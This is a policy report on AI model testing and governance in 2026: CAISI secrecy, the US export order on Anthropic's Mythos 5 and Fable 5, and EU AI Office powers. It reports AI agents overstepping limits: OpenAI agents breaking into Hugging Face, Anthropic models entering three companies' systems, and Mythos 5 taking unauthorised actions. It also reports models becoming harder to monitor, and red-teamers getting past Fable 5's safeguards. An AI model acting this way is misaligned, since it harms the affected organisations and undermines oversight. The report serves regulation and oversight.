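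The first questions from Congress came from the president's own party in June, although the Associated Press dates them to August. In *CAISI Letter*, sent to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical, but asked that CAISI be able to work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses to avoid unsafe Chinese models. In a letter of 13 August, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the directors' departures, the removal of the agreements and the block on reports, and to reply by 1 September.

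By November the dispute was about CAISI's independence as well as its unpublished results. The Associated Press based its account of the informal reporting on two unnamed former officials and did not identify the White House office involved. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think working closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

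There is some evidence for the more favourable view. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's newest model days before the government restricted foreign access to it in June, but Transformer concludes that its evaluations had little influence on that decision. A centre with a direct line to the White House might have had more influence. Kratsios also seems to have become more supportive of CAISI's testing. In January he wanted CAISI to concentrate on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. In July he told a House hearing that testing and evaluation required resources and that CAISI could use more, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the bill to put CAISI into law, thought it would need close to $100 million a year, ten times its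 allocation.

CAISI could gain influence in Washington without becoming more useful abroad. A centre that advises the president in private can be frank and effective but still give foreign authorities nothing they can check.

### Relying on an assessment that nobody outside can read

If an American company told the AI Office that CAISI had tested its new model and found no serious cyber risk, the Office would have to take the quality of the test on trust. It could look up the tasks, token limits and settings for DeepSeek V4, but for the new model it would not know whether the testers had switched off the safeguards or given the model enough time to succeed. It also could not tell whether the conclusion was the testers' own or had been softened by someone at the White House.

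Even if the Office trusted the testers, the classified process in the June order would be too narrow, because it covers only cyber capabilities, one of the four risks that signatories of the Code must examine. The American threshold also has a different purpose. It determines which models the government wants to see early, so a model below it could still pose more risk than the AI Office considers acceptable.

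The government has serious reasons for some secrecy. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) points out that advanced models can find unknown vulnerabilities and write working exploits with little human help. If the NSA builds a test around an unpatched flaw, publishing the task would help attackers. Ranking models by their ability to attack could also show foreign spies which one to steal. But these are mainly reasons to withhold tasks and transcripts. AISI published success rates, token limits and caveats for Mythos Preview without revealing a usable attack, and CAISI itself released scores for the same model after the halt.

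The halt cannot explain why the EU did not rely on American assessments before June 2026. CAISI's 2024 reports were public and detailed, but there is no public evidence that the AI Office considered them enough to base its own decision on. The Office also had few decisions to make about particular models until its enforcement powers began in August 2026.

For now, European officials can learn more from the UK's AISI than from CAISI, its US counterpart. AISI has continued to report on American models, and in August it disclosed unauthorised actions by Mythos 5. According to Transformer, the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. However, AISI can only report on models that companies let it test, and Anthropic did not let it test Mythos 5.1 before release.

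## The US export order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The executive order of 2 June 2026 ruled out compulsory licensing of frontier models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its two newest models. The requirement lasted 18 days, and its wording covered every foreign testing body, including AISI.

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected Project Glasswing partners.

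### The letter of 12 June

American export rules normally set out in advance which goods, software and technology need a licence, and for which destinations. The Commerce Department can also send an "is-informed" letter telling a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation, and the department does not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China.

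Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was much broader. It required a licence to supply the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or an organisation not incorporated there. The letter also covered "deemed exports", which means that a company releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is legally treated as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to let an Indian engineer in its San Francisco office use Mythos 5, just as it did to supply a bank in Frankfurt. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties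 for breaches, the Miami Herald reported.

The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the order in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. According to an expert cited by the Miami Herald, the department had never used that power before. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

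The letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday and took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. The Next Web reported that Cisco and the industrial-cybersecurity company Dragos also kept access to Mythos Preview, the model from April.

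### The stated concern and Anthropic's reply

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. According to an account that soon emerged, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and obtained information about software vulnerabilities. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. David Sacks said the White House had then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei had refused.

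Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. It argued that companies could release almost no new models if officials withdrew every model with such a weakness. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. This is a strong reply if accurate, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself and the government offered no public evidence to check it against.

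Both testing centres had examined Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the original safeguards and an improved version, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". On the day of the launch, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team (the staff who attack models to find weaknesses), wrote that his colleagues had got past some of the safeguards within hours. He also reported "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. The two findings are compatible, because specialists can still get past safeguards that are stronger than any earlier ones. But the public learned of CAISI's finding through Anthropic's paraphrase and of AISI's through a social media post, so a regulator could hardly have based a decision on either.

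Anthropic's account of the order mentions only the Amazon report. SiliconANGLE had earlier suggested that AISI's work might have prompted the order, which would have meant that Washington acted on a foreign assessment.

### How the order ended

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June with a second letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained under export control.

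The department had considered "diversion risks", the danger that a model would pass from an approved user to someone else. Semafor reports that American officials had worried about a Glasswing partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

The exemption depended on a person's employer more than on their nationality. A British engineer could use Mythos 5 at a listed American bank, but not at AISI unless AISI was also listed. The press reports mention only American institutions.

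On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to security commitments by Anthropic. The company published four:

- It will give designated American government partners early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them test.
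- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help to develop a voluntary security and testing standard for the industry.

Anthropic presented these partly as a continuation of existing work and did not call them legal conditions. None provides for testing by a foreign government. Technical evidence may have been only part of the reason for the reversal, since Transformer reports that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

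Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to the approved American organisations, but not to everyone who had used it before. It said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other partners at home and abroad. Foreign partners were therefore still waiting after the licence requirement ended. Their access now depended on an informal understanding between Anthropic and Washington, which is harder for outsiders to see or challenge than a formal order.

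### What happened to AISI and ENISA

It is unclear what happened to AISI's access. Anthropic said on 12 June that the institute was among the bodies that had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. But that statement, Anthropic's post of 30 June and the reports by Axios and Semafor do not show whether AISI then lost access, received a licence or appeared in the annex. The letter's wording covered AISI, and Anthropic said it had suspended all users, so the institute probably lost access for at least two weeks. In August, AISI disclosed that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test, but that test may have taken place before the order.

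The British government asked for an exemption and reportedly failed to get one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a Telegraph report in which an unnamed source saw "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain, and adds that officials expected any relaxation to apply globally. The request seems to have been about British users in general. The MP Tom Tugendhat, for example, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access. The White House could have refused that request and still let a few government testers continue, so the refusal does not prove that it cut off AISI's access.

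By 1 June, Anthropic had offered ENISA a place in Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). After the order, an ENISA spokesperson told reporters that the agency would no longer get access, according to National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access*. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes ENISA as having been cut off, but the agency had not yet received access. The Commission said on 1 July that the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

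In ENISA's case, an American security measure directly delayed a test by an EU body. But the order may not have forced Anthropic to withdraw the whole offer. It did not cover Mythos Preview, and Anthropic could perhaps have given ENISA that model instead. The company may have wanted ENISA to start with the newer version, or thought it unwise to add a foreign agency that week.

The order also accounts for only part of ENISA's wait. The licence requirement was in force for 18 of the roughly 100 days between Bloomberg's report of the offer and the Commission's confirmation that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Anthropic's continuing coordination with Washington could explain some of the remaining delay.

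### Whether using a hosted model is an export

If an AISI engineer in London sends an instruction to Mythos 5 on a server in Virginia and receives an answer, the model's weights (the billions of numbers it learned in training) stay on the server. Several lawyers doubt the order's assumption that Anthropic exports something in this exchange.

The Commerce Department's earlier guidance supports the opposite view. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the department concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. Its members apparently thought the department lacked that power, although they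 may only have wanted to remove doubt.

The deemed export rule raises a similar problem because it requires a "release" of technology or source code, and the department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Its lawyers could reply that access eventually gives away much of the technology, because a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the executable version of ordinary software as a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes work out the source code from it.

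The government's best argument may be that some of the model's answers are technology covered by export rules. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so Rozenshtein thinks an answer that helps someone build a controlled cyber-attack tool could arguably qualify. That would justify controls on dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use would also require evidence that Anthropic's filters could not block them. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could do this.

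The military intelligence ground is especially weak for foreign testers. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the government a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. But the regulation is tied to particular countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it to require licences worldwide. AISI and ENISA don't work for Chinese or Russian intelligence, so the department would have to argue that the model might leak to those services through the testers.

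Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, but the department withdrew it a week later, so a court may never resolve these questions. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours, so the doubts did not protect anyone's access in the meantime. Another company facing criminal penalties would probably do the same.

### What a foreign tester might need a licence for

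The legal commentary is mainly about access to models and contains little about test results. The table extends the commentary's reasoning to the main things a foreign tester might do or receive.

| Activity | Under the June order | Without such an order |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests through an interface | Licence required | Probably no licence, on the department's earlier guidance |
| Receiving a copy of the weights | Licence required | The clearest case of an export, but the administration dropped the 2025 rule that specifically controlled weights |
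| Receiving records that contain working attacks | Not mentioned | Unsettled, because some records might count as controlled technology |
| Receiving scores and general conclusions | Not mentioned | Probably no licence |

The first row matters most for the AI Office and ENISA, because a tester can measure a model's abilities through an interface without holding a copy, even if the model's safeguards have been removed. A copy of the weights would allow deeper research into how the model works, but handing one over would be much riskier for the company.

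The order covered the models but not reports about them. Nobody could learn how to attack a network from a success rate of three in ten, but they might from a complete transcript containing a working attack. On Rozenshtein's reasoning, such a transcript could count as controlled technology. If AISI then sent it to the AI Office as evidence for a finding, the US government might treat that as a re-export, because US rules can still apply when American technology moves from one foreign country to another.

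Publication avoids most of this difficulty, because export rules generally do not cover information that is already public. The administration's instruction to CAISI to stop publishing also leaves private exchanges as the main way for the centre's results to reach Europe, and export law is more likely to apply to private exchanges.

Anthropic announced its letter immediately, but another company could refuse a European tester access without disclosing that it had received a similar order. The tester might then not know whether the company was legally barred from giving access or just unwilling. If the AI Office used its legal powers to demand access while such an order was in force, the company would need an American licence to comply with European law.

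### British and European partners under the order

The order's wording made no exception for any ally, and its first relaxation favoured American institutions over all foreign ones. It therefore does not support the idea that the US trusts its British partners and distrusts its European ones. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, likewise argues against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe or any other ally. The Commission's complaint that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" applied equally to the treatment of the UK and the EU.

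AISI was still better placed than ENISA after the order because it had already worked with Anthropic, not because the order favoured it. AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and could keep using its findings after Anthropic switched the model off, while ENISA had only received an invitation.

Evidence that AISI had quietly received a licence would change this assessment, because it would mean American officials had made an exception for British testers while ENISA waited. The reported refusal of a British exemption makes such a licence less likely, but the report comes from a single unnamed source.

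## The Commission's first use of its powers over frontier models

On 2 August 2026, while ENISA was still waiting for Mythos 5, the Commission gained the power to demand access to models instead of asking for it. It can also demand documents, require a company to change or withdraw a model, and impose fines. By early December it had sent companies two rounds of questions but had not announced any evaluation, required measure or fine.

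### The four powers

The AI Office has held technical discussions with providers since 2025. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes these discussions as the "first tool of choice". The Office may use its formal powers when the discussions are not enough.

| Power | Main condition | What the Commission can do | Announced use by early December 2026 |
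|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | It needs the information to check compliance | Demand documents and answers | August and November |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk | Demand access to the model | None |
| Measures (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate | Require compliance, safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | None |
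| Fine (Article 101) | The company broke the rules intentionally or negligently | Fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request information from a company, which must reply. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Commission can also send a request on behalf of its scientific panel of independent experts if the panel shows why it needs the information.

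The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office may test a model to check whether the company complies with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also test a model with systemic risk to investigate a danger at EU level, without sending questions first. The most obvious trigger is an alert from the scientific panel, though the Act does not require an alert. If criminals used Heron, the invented model from Larkfield, to shut down hospitals in several countries, the Office could evaluate the model without questioning Larkfield first. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

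Article 93 sets different conditions for the measures the European Commission can take. The Commission can require safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The article sets no such condition for restricting or withdrawing a model, although a court would probably expect strong evidence for a step that drastic. A company can also offer safeguards during talks, and the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

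The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a company for breaking the Act's rules on these models, for refusing to provide information or access or to take a requested measure, or for giving misleading answers. For a company with a turnover above €500 million, the ceiling is 3% of turnover, so one with €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) mentions fines of up to 7% of turnover, but that figure is for other breaches of the Act. The Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to reply before it imposes a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

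### The rules for evaluations

The Commission adopted detailed rules on 20 July in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, so the Commission had the power to evaluate models for eight days before it had a procedure for doing so.

Besides sending questions to a model through an interface, the Commission can ask for access to its source code, its weights and the servers that host it, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can also ask for every level of access that the company gives its own employees. As written, these powers go further than the access that OpenAI and Anthropic said they gave AISI in 2025.

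Such broad access might let the Office study Mythos 5.1 through Fable 5.1, which reportedly has the same underlying model. If Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 in the EU, the Office could ask to test it without its stricter protections. The access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so Anthropic might object that evaluating Fable 5.1 does not require removing those protections.

The company may not impose technical limits that materially obstruct the test. The Commission can set minimum connection speeds. It can also make the company switch off logs of the testers' activity, because the company could otherwise learn the test tasks and train its next model to do well on them.

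Outside experts may carry out the evaluation. The Commission can choose them through an open call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, or through ordinary procurement. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When judging whether experts are independent, it must consider their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically exclude an expert, but they could rule out some of the best candidates, because testing has been voluntary and most outsiders could gain experience with unreleased models only through an agreement with a company. The company whose model is under evaluation can object to an expert.

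In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and the company appears to have broken the Act. This may be the Commission's fastest power, although a company could challenge the evidence in court.

After the Commission issues preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, the company has at least 21 days to respond. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually examine the Commission's unredacted file, provided they do not pass on the contents. A careless test would therefore be risky for the Commission, because these experts would look for faults in it.

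### The requests of August and November

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq's date of 29 August must be too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

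It is unclear how many frontier developers received questions about safety. Borak quotes a spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. Mondaq instead describes two sets of requests. One, about safety and security, went to an undisclosed group that included some of the most advanced developers. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions on their duties under Article 55.

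The safety questions covered protection against physical, human and AI-related threats, the use of outside experts to test models, and the monitoring of models after release. The AI Office titled the document "Simple request for information". This could mislead a recipient because, according to Mondaq, a company does not have to answer a "simple" request about some AI systems. Article 91 makes no such exception for general-purpose models, so a company that ignored the letter would risk a fine.

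By then there had been several serious incidents. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials told Reuters on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before the incidents became public. The officials said they would see whether a more formal follow-up was necessary.

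In October several outlets reported that the Commission was investigating the two companies over these incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews article, quotes Virkkunen telling a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The August letters covered the same subjects, so she may have been referring to those letters. However, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* presents the requests as following advice from the scientific panel, which Virkkunen had convened on 9 October. In either case, "investigation" overstates what had happened, because the Commission was asking questions and had not announced formal proceedings.

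The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a round of questions specifically about the incidents on 6 November. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

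Virkkunen said the two companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the reports did not give the Commission an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. The AI Office now has other sources, and Mätzler mentions a whistleblower tool, a complaints tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build products on someone else's model.

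The Office was still analysing the August replies when it sent the November questions. Uuk's summary of the AI Board's 18 November meeting does not mention a consultation about an evaluation. This is only weak evidence that no evaluation had started, since the Office might have consulted the Board confidentially or in writing. Campaigners published an open letter that month urging the Commission to move on from requests for information to evaluations, which is stronger evidence.

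### Who could carry out an evaluation

Most of the 40 or so people in the AI safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Virkkunen's reply, which Pisonero Hernández reported. The unit is therefore better prepared for a cyber test than its small size suggests, though the reply does not show how many staff have evaluated a frontier model. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

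The scientific panel adds 60 experts, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The experts could help the Office choose tests and interpret the results. But running hundreds of attempts against a simulated network also takes engineers, software and computing power, which a panel of advisers does not automatically provide.

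Contractors could fill part of this gap. In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for technical help with AI safety, and according to the European Commission, one part of the tender covers evaluating the safety and security of AI agents. This work would be directly useful because agents caused the incidents at Hugging Face and elsewhere.

The Office is also working out how to judge the outside evaluators that companies use. At a workshop on 15 July with experts from 19 organisations, it proposed a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The participants asked for clearer criteria, especially on financial and managerial independence. In October, the Office published the European Commission's report *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A good scoring system would help the Office decide how much weight to give a test in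 a Model Report, but it would not give the Office test results of its own.

The July rules require outside experts to follow security protocols and keep information confidential, but do not mention security clearances or classified premises. Most tests can run through a secure connection without either, but the Commission would need cleared staff and suitable rooms to use secret test material.

### Criticism of the pace

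The open letter came from three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, and its supporters included two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, it called on EU leaders to follow up the requests with every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. It also argued that the most demanding duties depend on what companies themselves declare, so the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

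Virkkunen maintains that the EU has the tools it needs. She told reporters in Lisbon that the first actions are always requests for information and that investigations could follow.

Her answer is reasonable for an ordinary compliance check, because the Act tells the Office to gather information before it evaluates a model. It is less convincing after the summer's incidents, because the second ground for an evaluation does not require the Office to gather information first. Seventy-four days passed between the first requests and the specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Within ten days of the first requests, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI GPT-6 Astra. A regulator that takes several months to study a company's answers may evaluate a model that the company has already replaced.

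The Commission loses little legally by waiting. It has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and each formal request restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. It may also want its first case to survive a court challenge. Those are good reasons to take time over a fine, but they do not explain why the Office could not start testing sooner. Staff shortages or doubts about whether the Act covers models still in testing are more likely explanations, though the Commission has given neither.

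### Testing before release

AISI has the testing record that the AI Office lacks, but it could do nothing when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The AI Office could have threatened a fine, though only if the model was on the EU market. That makes it difficult to compel a test before release.

Press reports disagree on whether the Commission can evaluate models before release. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can. But the Act's exemption for research and testing suggests otherwise, and a Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped, as happened with Hugging Face.

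The official's statement suggests that the Commission does not intend to demand access to models during development. The Commission could argue that it has the power to do so, because the duty to notify it of a coming model already applies at that stage and Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. But these points do not establish that the power begins that early.

Even after release, a compulsory test would take time. Suppose Larkfield releases Heron on 14 September 2027 and the Office, dissatisfied with the Model Report, asks for more information a week later. It gives Larkfield three weeks to answer and spends two weeks reading the reply. The Office then takes a week to consult the Board and adopt a decision on access, Larkfield has two weeks to set up the access, and the tests last four weeks. The results arrive on 14 December, 13 weeks after the release. If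 the Office relied on the second ground and skipped the request for information, it could have the results on 9 November.

The powers could still help the Office get earlier access by agreement. If Larkfield knows that the Office can demand access to a model on the day of its release, the company may prefer to allow testing beforehand, when it can still fix a problem without withdrawing a product. Article 92 allows the Office to start talks with a company about its internal tests and safeguards before demanding access. The Office might also be able to test a model before its general release if the company first releases it to a few European customers, since a limited release can already place the model on the market.

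None of this helps if a company launches only in the United States, or launches everywhere on the same day and refuses to cooperate beforehand. Like AISI, the AI Office would need the company's consent to test such a model before release.

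## The transatlantic political dispute and what it changed

Since January 2025 the Trump administration has opposed the EU's digital rules with speeches, tariff threats and visa bans. Over the same period the AI Office has had no reported access to an unreleased American model. The Office was already far behind AISI in its dealings with the US institute when Trump returned to power, so the dispute may not explain this lack of access.

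### The dialogue of 2024

The EU and the US announced their cooperation on AI safety in April 2024, four days after the UK and the US signed their memorandum. The White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024) committed the AI Office and the US institute to a "Dialogue" on benchmarks, potential risks and technological trends. They were to exchange scientific information, but the statement did not promise joint tests or shared access to models. Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the Commission, expected the dialogue to lead to "something much more tangible", according to Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* (2024).

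The first session took place in Washington that July. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* lists three topics: watermarks for AI-generated content, government computing infrastructure, and AI for societal good, mainly weather modelling. It does not list frontier model testing. Senior officials reviewed the Trade and Technology Council's wider work in September (European Commission, 2024), but there is no public record of a second AI dialogue session.

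By the end of that year, the British and American institutes had tested two unreleased models together. The AI Office had no such partnership. A likely reason is that it was new, had few testers and had no agreements with the companies. Hostility to the EU cannot explain the difference, because the Biden administration was on good terms with both London and Brussels. The dialogue might have become more like the British arrangement if relations had stayed friendly, so the dispute may have prevented a future testing partnership, though there was no existing one to end.

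### The Paris summit

The disagreement became public at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance warned Europe against excessive regulation. About 60 countries signed a declaration in favour of open, inclusive and safe AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. Both had signed similar texts at earlier summits, according to Euro2day's *ΗΠΑ και Βρετανία δεν υπέγραψαν τη διακήρυξη για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of a Financial Times report. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. An official from a signatory country said that the Americans disliked its language on multilateral cooperation.

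The refusals changed little for AI testing. The declaration was not binding, and ECFR's *Regulate or stagnate* (2025) notes that it only acknowledged the need for cooperation on governance. AISI and the AI Office still ran tests together that year in the international network, and the United States remained a member.

European leaders were also becoming less enthusiastic about regulation. President Macron told the summit that Europe would simplify its approach, according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* reports that the Commission soon withdrew a proposed law that would have made it easier to sue companies over harm caused by AI. The Commission kept the AI Act's duties for frontier models.

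### The American case against EU rules

The main American complaint is that EU rules cost American companies too much. According to PYMNTS, Vance said in Paris that the EU's privacy law and its Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, imposed excessive compliance costs, particularly on smaller firms. The broader complaint has some basis in the AI Act, because most frontier developers are American and the Commission can fine them a share of their worldwide turnover. However, the Act's safety duties for the most capable models fall mainly on large companies and would apply equally to a French model with the same capabilities.

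In spring 2025 the US mission to the EU also pressed the Commission to reconsider the draft Code of Practice, according to Bloomberg. The Commission published the Code in July, about two months late. American pressure may have contributed to the delay, but the final version still requires Model Reports, and most of the leading American developers signed it.

The two sides agreed a tariff truce at Turnberry in Scotland the same month. Despite American efforts, it left out the EU's technology rules, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Comisarul european pentru comerț va merge în SUA la sfârșitul lunii*. The joint statement that followed in August 2025 included a general promise to address unjustified barriers to digital trade, but did not mention the AI Act or model testing. The two sides also said they intended to recognise each other's car standards. They were therefore willing to discuss mutual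 recognition during a trade dispute, though AI models lack the long-established safety standards that cars have.

Days later, Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American companies. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the AI Act when it was drafted, and two were British. None of them worked for the AI Office. The bans could still make EU officials more cautious about enforcing rules against American companies, and similar bans on the Office's staff would stop them from visiting American laboratories. There is no public sign of such bans, and six months later a Commission delegation travelled to Washington for talks on AI and other digital matters.

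Scott argues in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* (2026) that political rhetoric is hampering cooperation even on nominally apolitical matters. He ran workshops on transatlantic digital policy and regards the White House's attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026 as a turning point for European officials. A loss of trust could make it harder for each side to recognize the other's assessments, but neither has publicly rejected one on these grounds.

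### The digital talks of 2026

In spring 2026 the Commission confirmed talks with Washington about a new dialogue on digital policy. InfoCom's *Διάλογος Βρυξελλών και Ουάσιγκτον για την εφαρμογή ψηφιακών κανόνων* (2026) relays a report in the German newspaper Handelsblatt that the two sides were considering a joint body that would give Washington a role in how the Commission applied its technology and competition rules to American companies. In return, the United States was offering lower tariffs on goods such as machinery and steel products. The Commission said the aim was to clear up misunderstandings and improve cooperation. At the end of April the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said Brussels had agreed to a dialogue but would not give up any of its legislation, according to European Pravda's *Брюссель і Вашингтон домовились про новий діалог щодо цифрового ринку* (2026).

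Roberto Viola, the senior Commission official who had helped launch the 2024 dialogue, led the delegation to Washington in late June. The planned topics included AI, cybersecurity, chips and digital trade, according to Mitk.am's *Բրյուսելը հակադարձում է Թրամփի տեխնոլոգիական սպառնալիքներին* (2026). Speaking for the Commission, Regnier did not rule out discussing foreign access to AI models. A few days earlier, Trump had threatened tariffs on EU countries that tax digital services, and the State Department had called the EU's plans for technological sovereignty protectionist.

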